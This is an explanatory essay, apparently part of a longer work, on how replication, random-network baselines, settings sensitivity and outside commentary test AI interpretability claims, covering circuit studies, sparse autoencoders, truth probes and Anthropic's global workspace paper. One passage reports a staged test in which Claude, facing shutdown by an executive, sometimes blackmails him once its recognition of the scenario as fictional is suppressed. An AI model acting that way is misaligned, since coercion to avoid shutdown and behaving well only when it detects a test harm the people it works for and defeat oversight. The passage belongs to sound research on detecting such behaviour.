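Suppose a team trains a truth probe on a list in which the true statements happen to be shorter than the false ones. The probe may learn to recognise short statements instead of true ones. Another team that writes new code and trains a probe on a different model, but borrows the list, will probably get the same high accuracy. This replication would show that the result is repeatable but not that it is valid, since both probes may be detecting length rather than truth.

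A replication exposes a fault in the original method only if the replicators happen to change the part that causes it. Researchers can also look for such faults deliberately, by varying the analysis to see whether the conclusion changes, or by running the method on a case where there is nothing to find.

### Thousands of defensible settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis on a large scale. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes an account of the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same account if they chose different but defensible settings. Mahale tested this on the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, using the library that Miller and colleagues released. Miller and colleagues had tested published circuits in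 different ways, whereas Mahale reran the search for a circuit under each combination of settings.

The analyst had to make seven choices: how to rank the model's connections by importance, what to replace a disabled connection's activity with, which altered prompts to take that replacement from, how to measure whether a circuit does the task, how strict a cut-off to apply, how to word the prompts, and which sample of prompts to use. Every option came from a published implementation, and together they gave 18,480 combinations.

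Mahale registered the study in advance, setting the thresholds for success on 6 August 2026 and saving a dated analysis plan in a public code repository before the main run. The plan included a draft abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, so that Mahale could not present either as a surprise. A separate log lists every departure from the plan and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the result it affected. The finished paper is dated 12 August. The repository is Mahale's own, so this is a weaker guarantee than registration with an outside body, but it is more than most interpretability papers offer.

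A short program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about the model. At the main level of detail, the statement gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit has few, a moderate number or many components. Two combinations of settings produce a "flip" if their statements differ. The flip rate is the chance that two combinations picked at random will disagree:

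flip rate = 1 − (number of agreeing pairs ÷ number of all pairs)

If six of ten analysts name the early layers and four name the late ones, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of analysts agree and 24 disagree, so the flip rate is 53%.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. Under the plan, a rate above 20% would count as unstable evidence. The most common statement, from 41% of the usable combinations, was that the behaviour depends on many components in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. A regulator who received both would have two incompatible accounts of the same behaviour in the same model.

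An obvious remedy is for a standards body to require one choice for the most influential setting. Mahale calculated what would happen if every analyst had to make the same choice for one setting but could choose the others freely.

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Options tested | Flip rate that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of whether the circuit does the task (the metric) | 4 | 0.594 | 0.138 |
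| Replacement for disabled activity | 7 | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Method of ranking connections | 6 | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Cut-off | 3 | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Altered prompts that supply the replacement | 4 | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Wording of prompts | 2 | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Sample of prompts | 5 | 0.731 | 0.001 |

Fixing the metric helps most, but two analysts would still disagree about 59% of the time.

Circuit size depends on these settings and matters more than any of them. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers they named, the flip rate fell to 27%, so a good part of the headline figure reflects disagreement about circuit size. But the 27% averages rates of 34% to 58% for each size up to 2,000 connections with a rate of zero at 5,000 and above. The rate was probably zero there because circuits that large include nearly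 every component, whichever settings produced them.

Different circuits could still be different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale cites a 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which structurally distinct circuits did the same computation. To test this possibility, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right about half the time will agree on about half the prompts by chance. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is strong evidence against a single shared mechanism.

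However, the circuits that the software found did better than random sets of connections of the same size, with a flip rate of 27% against 42%.

The 73% figure may not hold generally, because Mahale studied only one small model and one task. Under the cut-off rule, 52% of the combinations that ran had no acceptable circuit. That share was much higher for some metrics than others, so one metric supplied about half of the usable results instead of a quarter. The flip rate also gives every option equal weight, including options from published software that a specialist might not pick for this task, so specialists might agree more often than the grid suggests. The library lacks some defensible options, and adding them would lower the rate if they mostly supported the most common statement. Their absence therefore doesn't make the figure a lower bound, contrary to Mahale's claim.

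The paper is a preprint less than two months old, and the only checks it reports are the author's own. One script recalculates the main figures from the stored results, which is a reproduction. Mahale planned a smaller version of the study on a second model, Pythia-160m, and specified in advance what would count as a successful replication, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Until someone does, the paper is best read as showing that this can happen on a much-studied task.

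Sensitivity to settings is still a serious problem for replication. A second team that copies the original settings will probably find much the same circuit and report success, without learning that most other combinations of reasonable settings would have led to a different conclusion.

### The dead salmon

A method can find something where there is nothing, as a well-known neuroscience study showed. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time identified spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations.

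The error was a failure to correct for the number of statistical tests. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and each one is tested separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms. A second laboratory that ran the same analysis on another dead salmon would presumably have found active spots too, and might have reported a successful replication.

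Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with the usual architecture but random weights instead of trained ones. Such a network has learned nothing, so an explanation of how it judges sentiment or grammar must be an artefact. They cite earlier studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods all gave plausible explanations of random networks. In their simplest example, they fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised copy of BERT, an older language model. A probe on its internal activity distinguished positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

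The probe could succeed even if the network had learned nothing. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different patterns of activity, and a probe can learn which pattern goes with which label. Comparing the probe with random guessing therefore cannot show whether the trained network computed the information or it was already in the words.

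Méloux and colleagues propose comparing it with random networks instead. The researchers train the same kind of probe on, say, 100 randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the probe on the real one:

p = (1 + random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + all random networks)

If four of the 100 do as well, p is 5/101, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

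They tried this on three probing tasks. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline.

The last task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After a pass through the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was large and statistically clear. So the model appears to build up some knowledge of geography, but much of what a probe reads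 from its later layers was already in the embeddings.

These results show that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT's other layers computed information about grammar or sentiment, though those layers may still contain it. The sentiment test may also have been too small to detect a modest advantage, since the trained model's lead over the random copies grew in later layers. NLP researchers had known about random baselines for years, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, so the main contribution is a standard test that people can apply to other methods.

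### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues consider the random-network test a very low bar. A finding can pass the test and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They illustrate this with a tiny network whose one input is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1.

If a network has two parts, A and B, and works perfectly with either one disabled, one researcher may disable B and conclude that A is the circuit, while another disables A and concludes that B is. Both circuits get a perfect score on the standard test, and anyone who repeats either experiment will confirm it. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the disagreement, since A and B are the same size. But if someone forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and the account that includes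 only B wrongly predicts 0. The same test with B rules out the account that includes only A, which leaves the account that includes both.

They therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like a poll's estimate of a party's support. The researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer (for instance, what the output will be if someone disables a given part), which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure a wrong answer. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error:

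average error = mean gap between the network's answers and the explanation's answers, over all the chosen questions

They would also report the uncertainty and, if several explanations do equally well, all of them. For the tiny network, before anyone forced A or B to a value, the honest report would have been that either part is enough. The contradictory papers on group arithmetic might have caused less trouble if each had presented its account as one of several candidates.

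Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. This is their answer to the objection that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. They also accept that researchers could choose the questions so that a favourite explanation wins, and their scheme only makes researchers disclose the choice. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the rival explanations, and the paper leaves that problem open.

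The demand for a comparison with random networks is much easier to meet than the others. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 0.05 significance level, and some substitutes, such as shuffling the labels, need no new network. The paper says researchers exploring a model for ideas needn't do any of this, but that exemption doesn't cover a developer offering a finding to a regulator.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

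Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in a paper that ICLR accepted for 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models, then automatically scored 100 components sampled from each SAE. A language model read passages where a component was active and wrote a description of the component. The model then read other passages with some tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether the highlighting was right. A component counts as interpretable if the model usually judges correctly.

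In many settings, components from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, even though the random networks had learned nothing for them to represent. The random networks still preserved the identity of each word, and that was probably enough for a good score. In a control that removed this information by giving each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

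Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each component. In the trained models, components in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, components in every layer mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. Simple components do well on the automatic score because a description such as "active on the word 'file'" is easy to write and check.

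Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's first large SAE study, said in a LessWrong discussion that his team had already run a version of this experiment and found the SAE much less interpretable when the model's weights were random. A separate forum thread about the newer result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, quotes the study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), on what the team found. With random weights, many components responded to single tokens. The rest were active on seemingly arbitrary pieces of text, and the team could not find interpretations for them that made much sense.

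The two findings are compatible. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored relatively badly in the smallest Pythia models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Jermyn's team studied a single layer and inspected the components directly. Even in their experiment, the automatic scores may have been less decisive than human judgement. Heap and colleagues cite the study as one where automatic scores differed between the trained and random networks, but another participant in Jermyn's discussion remembered the scores as similar and suspected that single-token components were the reason. Jermyn's reply is therefore good evidence that SAEs learn more from a trained model than from a random one, but it doesn't show that automatic scores reliably measure the difference.

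Heap and colleagues now say much the same. Their paper first appeared as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", the title under which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it. They now summarize the evidence more fairly. The current title identifies the metrics as the problem, and they write that the result does not show that SAEs fail to find learned concepts in trained models.

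In the hypothetical loan case, the company might tell Dr Mora, the expert, that 90% of its SAE's components passed an automatic check and that an outside team got 90% on another model. If a random network would get 85%, both figures are weak evidence about what the model has learned, and even weaker evidence about the one component labelled "deception".

### What a reader can notice and what takes an experiment

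A careful reviewer could notice several of these faults in a manuscript. The text should show whether the authors compared a probe with random networks or only with guessing, whether they tried more than one metric, and whether they treat evidence that a layer contains information as evidence that the layer computes it. A reviewer can also ask whether trivial components might get high scores from an automatic metric. But a reviewer who notices that a test is missing can't learn its result by reading. Nobody could have predicted from the sentiment probe's large lead over guessing that random networks would do about as well.

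Other faults appear only when someone runs the code. One of the seven methods for ranking connections in Mahale's plan crashed in all 220 of its runs, on the library's standard task, because of an error inside the library. A paper's description of the method would not have revealed this. Someone also has to run the code to learn how often changing the metric changes the conclusion, or how many combinations of settings yield no circuit. A reproduction with the original settings would not answer either question.

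The faults that are hardest to find can only be found with new experiments. Comparing an SAE with a random baseline requires randomising the model and training another SAE on it. Choosing between A and B in the tiny network requires an intervention that the original researchers did not make. Showing that a truth probe detects short statements rather than true ones requires writing a new list in which length and truth are unrelated, and testing the probe on it.

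### What a replication report needs

A successful replication supports a finding only if an artefact would have been likely to fail it. If an artefact would replicate as easily as a sound finding, success leaves the chance that the finding is sound at the 78% from the earlier conference example. Suppose instead that the replicators add tests that nine in ten sound findings would pass but only one in ten artefacts would. Passing them raises the chance to about 97%. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why the design of a replication can matter more than the number of replications.

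For a replication to show more than repeatability, its report should first give the main result next to the same method's result on randomised networks or another suitable control. "The detector was right 92% of the time, and the same detector on 20 randomised copies was right 60 to 66% of the time" is much more useful to a regulator than "we also got 92%".

The report should also list the choices that a competent analyst could have made differently, and give the share of all combinations, including those that crashed or gave no result, that led to the same conclusion. Mahale suggests accepting a claim only if at least 80, 90 or 95% of the combinations support it, depending on how much disagreement the regulator will tolerate. The 80% threshold seems a reasonable starting point. But whoever draws up the list can influence the result by leaving out inconvenient choices, so the regulator, or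 someone with no stake in the finding, should approve the list before the experiments begin.

The replicators should name the most plausible rival explanation and describe a test that would distinguish it from the original finding. For the deception detector, the rival explanation might be that it responds only to the instruction to lie, which they could test with lies the model tells without being instructed to. If they could not run that test, perhaps because the company would not give them access to the model, they should say so in their report and claim only that the result is repeatable.

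## Public critique and invited commentary

Outside experts can test a finding by reading it closely and publishing their objections. Some do this uninvited, but Anthropic has also asked outsiders to comment on its papers and published their responses, as it did in July 2026 with a paper on a "global workspace" in language models.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 have a small set of internal representations that they can report, bring to mind on request and reason with. They say that most of the models' processing, including grammar and fluent writing, does not use these representations. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace shared by many specialised brain systems.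 Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

Their method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), estimates how a slight change in activity at one layer would alter what the model says, immediately or later in the text. They average this over 1,000 prompts, so the lens shows what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in the chosen layer)

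Multiplying the activity at that layer by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes an example in which the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They call the patterns the lens finds the J-space.

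### Comments that changed the paper

Anthropic published three commentaries with the paper, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The first is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the paper. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June, while the paper was still changing. They italicized passages about findings that arrived after their first draft, so readers can see what they originally objected to and how Anthropic responded.

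One objection, from Dehaene and Naccache, was that the draft had not shown "ignition", an all-or-none entry into the J-space. In people, ignition happens when a faint image becomes strong enough to cross a threshold. Brain activity then suddenly spreads and sustains itself, and the person becomes aware of the image. Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a model the same image at different contrasts to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

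Anthropic added an analysis that used ambiguous evidence instead. Early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space quickly settled on one possibility. Anthropic also asked the model to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, and its performance fell moderately, which suggests limited capacity. These tests only partly address the objection, because a model that has to answer must eventually settle on some interpretation. The published paper still describes it as unclear whether entry to the J-space resembles ignition in the brain.

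Dehaene and Naccache also thought the J-space held too much. Gurnee and colleagues had counted about 25 active concepts, whereas human working memory holds perhaps three or four items. The commentators suspected many of the 25 were different words for the same thing. A later analysis found only one or two coherent ideas in each layer and about six in total. These ideas changed abruptly when the topic changed. The correction is reasonable, but the new count depends on how one groups words into ideas.

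The most informative addition was an experiment, based on their suggestion, that set deliberate control against habit. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the early layers of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude was asked for a different country, it said "France" about five times as often. Removing the pattern from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The early pattern therefore seems to help the model hold back an obvious answer. The experiment could easily have found no difference between the two instructions.

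Not every suggestion led to a finished experiment. In response to one about memory over a delay, Lindsey proposed sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". Preliminary results suggested that the model needs the J-space when other words come between the two, but not when they are adjacent.

Dehaene and Naccache, who called the finding a landmark, have a stake in the outcome because a workspace that emerges unprompted in a machine supports their theory. Dehaene disclosed that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary, so an Anthropic model helped write an assessment of Anthropic's research. He deserves credit for the disclosure, and the commentary does list important differences from the brain, including the lack of self-sustaining activity, a body and a lasting memory of events.

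### A set, a stream or a workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long study whether AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. In the second commentary, they separate three claims that a reader of the paper could easily run together:

- **Privileged set:** some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also belong together, for example because they compete for entry and share the machinery that passes them on.
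- **GWT workspace:** the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory (GWT) describes, in which specialised modules all receive the same broadcast.

Butlin and colleagues find strong support for a privileged set. They see signs of a stream but are not convinced. Some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups might be largely unrelated. The J-lens could still find both, since both make the model more likely to say certain words.

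Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that copied J-space patterns more strongly than other patterns, and offered this as evidence of shared machinery. Butlin and colleagues note that the copying scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fraction of the J-space. They add that the lens selects patterns with large effects on the output, which could partly explain why those patterns have unusually wide influence inside the model.

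The paper offers no evidence of the separate modules in the full theory, and without them it is unclear what broadcasting to all modules would mean. Butlin and colleagues nevertheless accept the term "global workspace" as justified, though the title claims more than the evidence they find convincing supports. They are highly uncertain whether the findings bear on experience, but they think the findings should modestly raise the probability that language models have it.

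### Nanda's review and replication

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the third commentary, which he also posted on a forum as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026). He divides the paper into four claims and gives a verdict on each.

He accepts the scientific claim that models have a kind of working memory that stores intermediate steps. He also accepts that the J-lens is a good way to read it, better than an older method called the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to an earlier layer. He is only "somewhat persuaded" that the J-lens is useful in practice. He says he is not qualified to judge the comparison with a global workspace, which he finds the least interesting of the four.

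Anthropic had sent Nanda a draft, so he and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, could attempt a replication before publication. They used Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B, built the lens from 25 short prompts, and got mixed results.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Change what the model reports by swapping a pattern | Weak but positive effect |
| Find distinct bands of layers | Similar bands, but less clean and partly overlapping |
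| Make the model hold a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Read and swap concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Read the intended word behind a typing error | Replicated |
| Read a word that the text only hints at | Poor scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the test allowed one answer per item |
| Swap the middle step in factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better |
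| Change a planned rhyme in a poem | Failed |
| Follow the steps of a calculation | Failed |

Nanda's summary, that he replicated the core claims, is more favourable than this list. The last three rows matter most, because he had found the same experiments on Claude especially persuasive. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then look up its capital, or it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at "Paris" directly. In Claude's middle layers, swapping "France" changed the answer more effectively than swapping "Paris", which supports the two-step explanation, but in Qwen swapping "Paris" was more effective.

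He suspects that the factual questions were too easy for Qwen to need two steps. For the rhymes and the arithmetic, he suggests that his team may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be less capable. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them. His confidence in the working memory therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's own experiments on Claude and on his earlier expectation that something like it must exist, and he is open about both.

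Nanda is more cautious about the uses that would interest a regulator. He expects the J-lens to suggest hypotheses about odd behaviour, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. The lens detected hidden deceptive intent in one test, but he did not see the result as strong evidence that it would be useful in practice.

Nanda also questioned an experiment on blackmail. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down, but it never blackmails the executive. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes did so. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda thinks that the effect is probably real, but that the intervention may also have stopped the model from writing those words, which would itself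 change what it did next.

### Hoel's objections

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher whom Anthropic did not invite to comment, was much harsher. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (Hoel, 2026), he argues that the paper is circular. Scientists usually judge whether people were conscious of something by asking them to report it. If a theory also defines consciousness as whatever can be reported, its predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source and can never disagree. The J-lens finds representations by their influence on future words, so Hoel thinks it measures little more than reportability.

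Hoel supports this with a passage in which Gurnee and colleagues concede that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model is about to say, captures much of the same structure. They also concede that they drew the line between the "workspace" layers and the final "motor" layers, which prepare the output, partly after seeing the results. Hoel thinks that without that line, little would separate the workspace from the output.

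The objection is strong against anyone who uses the J-space to measure consciousness. It is weaker against the paper's narrower claims, which could have turned out false. A model might have kept one copy of "spider" for reports and another for working out the number of legs. Swapping the first would then have changed what it said it was thinking of, without changing the answer from 8 to 6. This is one answer to Hoel's question of how reportability could fail to involve reasoning. Butlin and colleagues share some of his doubts about how the lens is constructed, but they also say that nobody could have predicted all the effects of J-space patterns from the way the lens finds them.

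Hoel's other main objection is empirical. A diagram in the paper shows Sonnet 4.5's layers falling into three sharp blocks, which the researchers interpret as input, workspace and output. Hoel points out that they show this clearly for only one model and admit that the transitions are more gradual in some others. He reproduces an analysis of open models by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, apparently run with Anthropic's code, in which the three sharp blocks do not appear. He warns readers not to rely heavily on it, because it is an early result, not his own, and not an exact replication. But Nanda's invited replication also supports the objection, since he found two or three overlapping bands in Qwen where the paper describes one workspace.

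Hoel also complains that Anthropic has not released enough detail for a full replication, and predicts that the paper will never go through peer review. Nanda found that the replication took few resources and that the technical appendices were very helpful. The two are probably talking about different things, since anyone can build the lens for an open model, but only Anthropic can check how it produced the diagram for Sonnet 4.5.

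Hoel has his own interests, since he is starting an organisation to develop better theories of consciousness and advertises it in the post. He also spends several paragraphs on Anthropic's commercial motives for hinting that its models are conscious, but those motives don't affect whether the experiments are sound. An editor would probably have cut those paragraphs and kept the point about the diagram.

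### Tests since July

Outsiders began using the J-lens almost immediately. Anthropic released code for the core method and worked with Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, on a demonstration with open models. On 10 July, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that the site offered the lens for 12 models. In *JLence*, a programmer reimplemented the method from its description and ran it on a laptop with small Qwen and Gemma models. Although the tool is available, there have been few real tests of the claim.

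*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts, measuring how highly each ranked the word the model was about to produce. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also better at predicting words a few places further on, although the J-lens is supposed to be good at this. Using more data or adjusting the settings did not change the result.

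This is weak evidence against the paper. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, as the writer acknowledges, and the experiment did not test whether the model reasons with the patterns that the lens finds. But the writer checked the results carefully. One setting made the J-lens look better at 7 of the 11 layers, until the writer noticed that the lens was only predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens. The writer also tested another LessWrong user's claim that word frequency influences the readings, and found a correlation of 0.66, close to the 0.67 originally claimed. A journal would be unlikely to publish any of this, but it is useful to anyone building a detector with the lens.

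A reader of Nanda's review reported a test that is closer to what the regulator needs. The model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Sometimes it followed the hint without mentioning it, and the J-lens had to detect these cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the lens scored 0.75 and a simple program that counted the words in the prompt scored 0.69. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

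The reader also ran a control with nothing hidden to find. The lens scored 0.59, which the reader described as chance, although the stated interval of 0.53 to 0.66 lies just above 0.5. The difference is small, but a developer using the lens as evidence in a safety case would need to explain it.

### Compared with review by an editor

The commentaries on the workspace paper gave readers some things that peer review normally doesn't, but lacked some of its safeguards.

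| | Conference or journal review | Invited commentary on the workspace paper | Uninvited criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the critics | An editor or programme committee | Anthropic | The critics themselves |
| Who could block publication | The editor or committee | Only Anthropic | Nobody |
| Who could examine the model | Usually only the authors | Anthropic, although commentators could suggest experiments | Only Anthropic, although critics could test open models |
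| What the public can read | Reviews of accepted papers at some conferences, but at few journals | Signed commentaries, with notes on some later analyses | Whatever the critics publish |

Few conference papers receive this much attention. The commentators wrote at length and under their own names. One group prompted new experiments and another ran a replication, and conference reviewers rarely do either. Readers can also judge the criticism for themselves, which they usually can't do when a company says that experts have checked its work.

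The main weakness is that Anthropic chose the critics. Its introduction describes their expertise but not how it selected them or whether anyone declined. Two of the seven helped develop the theory the paper draws on. Hoel, who had already published objections to theories of this kind, was not one of the seven, and the invited commentaries do not take his circularity argument nearly as far. A company can therefore influence which objections appear beside its paper without asking anyone to tone down their criticism.

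The commentators also had no power over publication. If Butlin and colleagues had insisted on a weaker title, Anthropic could have ignored them. An editor could have made the change a condition of acceptance, as the ICLR programme chairs did when they asked for revisions to overstated claims about the "John and Mary" circuit. Because commentators lack this power, invited commentary would probably fall short of what the Ninth Circuit meant by peer review. A lawyer could still offer it as evidence that competent people had looked for flaws.

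The practice is older than the workspace paper. Distill's Circuits thread combined short articles with critical commentary. Anthropic's researchers credited it as an inspiration when they added a section of outside comments and replications to *Toy Models of Superposition*, their 2022 paper on how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. They had invited people who had already discussed early results with them. Nanda's 2023 SAE replication likewise began as a public comment on an Anthropic paper. Commenters like these understand the work well and can respond quickly, but they are less likely than strangers to doubt the whole approach.

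### Uninvited criticism of a knowledge probe

Some of the most useful criticism of interpretability findings has come from researchers whom nobody asked. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper that ICLR accepted for 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues described a way to train a truth probe without telling it which statements are true. They put each question to a model twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained the probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one:

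penalty = (P(yes version) + P(no version) − 1)² + (the smaller of the two probabilities)²

The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to every answer. Truth satisfies both conditions because exactly one of the two answers is correct. The probe did well on many sets of questions, so it seemed to offer a way to find out what a model represents as true even when its output contradicts it.

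Many properties other than truth also satisfy the conditions. Fabien Roger argued in a LessWrong post in March 2023 that the paper had shown less than some readers thought. That December, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can satisfy the conditions by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. Suppose that half the questions end with the word "banana" and the other half with "shed". A probe can assign 100% to the "yes" version and 0% to the "no" version of every "banana" question, and do the reverse for every "shed" question. This probe has zero penalty even though it has learned nothing about truth.

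They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added such words to film reviews at random, the method tended to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. They concluded that the method picks up whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activity.

Burns had anticipated part of the problem in a December 2022 forum post. He expected a model to contain only a few features that behave as consistently as truth does, so researchers could pick out the model's own beliefs from a short list. The DeepMind proof is a strong argument against relying on consistency alone to produce that list. It doesn't show that models have no internal representation of truth, or that the probe's reported accuracy on the original questions was wrong.

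The ICLR reviewers could in principle have noticed the gap, because it follows from the formula in the paper. Both criticisms came after publication, so a regulator who looked up only the paper would find a peer-reviewed truth probe and wouldn't learn of either criticism.

### The patching dispute

In the other case, the critics received a full public reply. Researchers often test what a part of a model's activity does by patching it, which means replacing it with the corresponding activity from another prompt. Some patch a single direction, which is a combination of many neurons' activity. If the output shifts toward what the other prompt would produce, they usually infer that the direction carries the relevant information.

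Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this inference can fail. Suppose a tiny network has an input of 0 or 1 and three internal values. A copies the input, but nothing reads it. B is always 0 in normal use, although the output would respond if it changed. C also copies the input and does the real work:

output = C + 2 × B

A researcher runs the network with an input of 0 and patches in activity from a run with an input of 1. Patching A or B alone has no effect, because nothing reads A and B is 0 in both runs. But if the researcher patches the direction that combines A and B equally, the difference in A is shared between them and both become 0.5. The output is now 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for an input of 1. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input, although the network never uses it in normal operation.

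The illusion requires one part of the activity that tracks the information but has no effect on the output, and another that is normally dormant but can affect the output when patching sets it to an unusual value. Patching several directions at once doesn't solve the problem, because the illusion remains if the added directions hardly vary. Makelov and colleagues reported such illusions in real language models, including on the "John and Mary" task. They also gave an example where other evidence supported a patching result, and did not reject the method altogether.

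Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including developers of one of the criticized methods, published a reply in January 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. They also blamed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice on how the critics had trained and evaluated the method, but credited the critics' examples with moving the field forward.

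Part of this disagreement is about what to call an illusion, and more experiments would not settle it. To test the factual part for a particular finding, researchers can check whether the patch works by pushing some part of the activity outside its normal range, and whether the direction still matters when they leave the dormant part alone. A regulator who received a patching result could ask for both checks without deciding which side was right. But the regulator would first have to know about the disagreement, and nobody was responsible for publishing the criticism and the reply together.

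### An attempt at peer review on the Alignment Forum

In early 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to bring something like peer review to the Alignment Forum. They asked readers to suggest posts, chose some to study and published their assessments. They hoped to learn how much better feedback gets when reviewers treat it as part of their job, and whether researchers can usefully review work outside their specialism.

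The series included only a few reviews, among them one of a post on how much computing power advanced AI might need and one of a research agenda on teaching human norms to machines. Neither was an interpretability finding, and the reviewers had no experiments to check. The series did not become a regular service, probably because careful reviewing took a lot of time and earned the reviewers little, and there was no editor to recruit replacements when they moved on to other work. Authors also had no need to wait for a review, because their posts were already public.

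### What silence is worth

Most findings never attract commentary from someone like Nanda or Hoel. A developer might argue that its detector has been public for a year and nobody has found anything wrong with it, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether anybody looked for problems.

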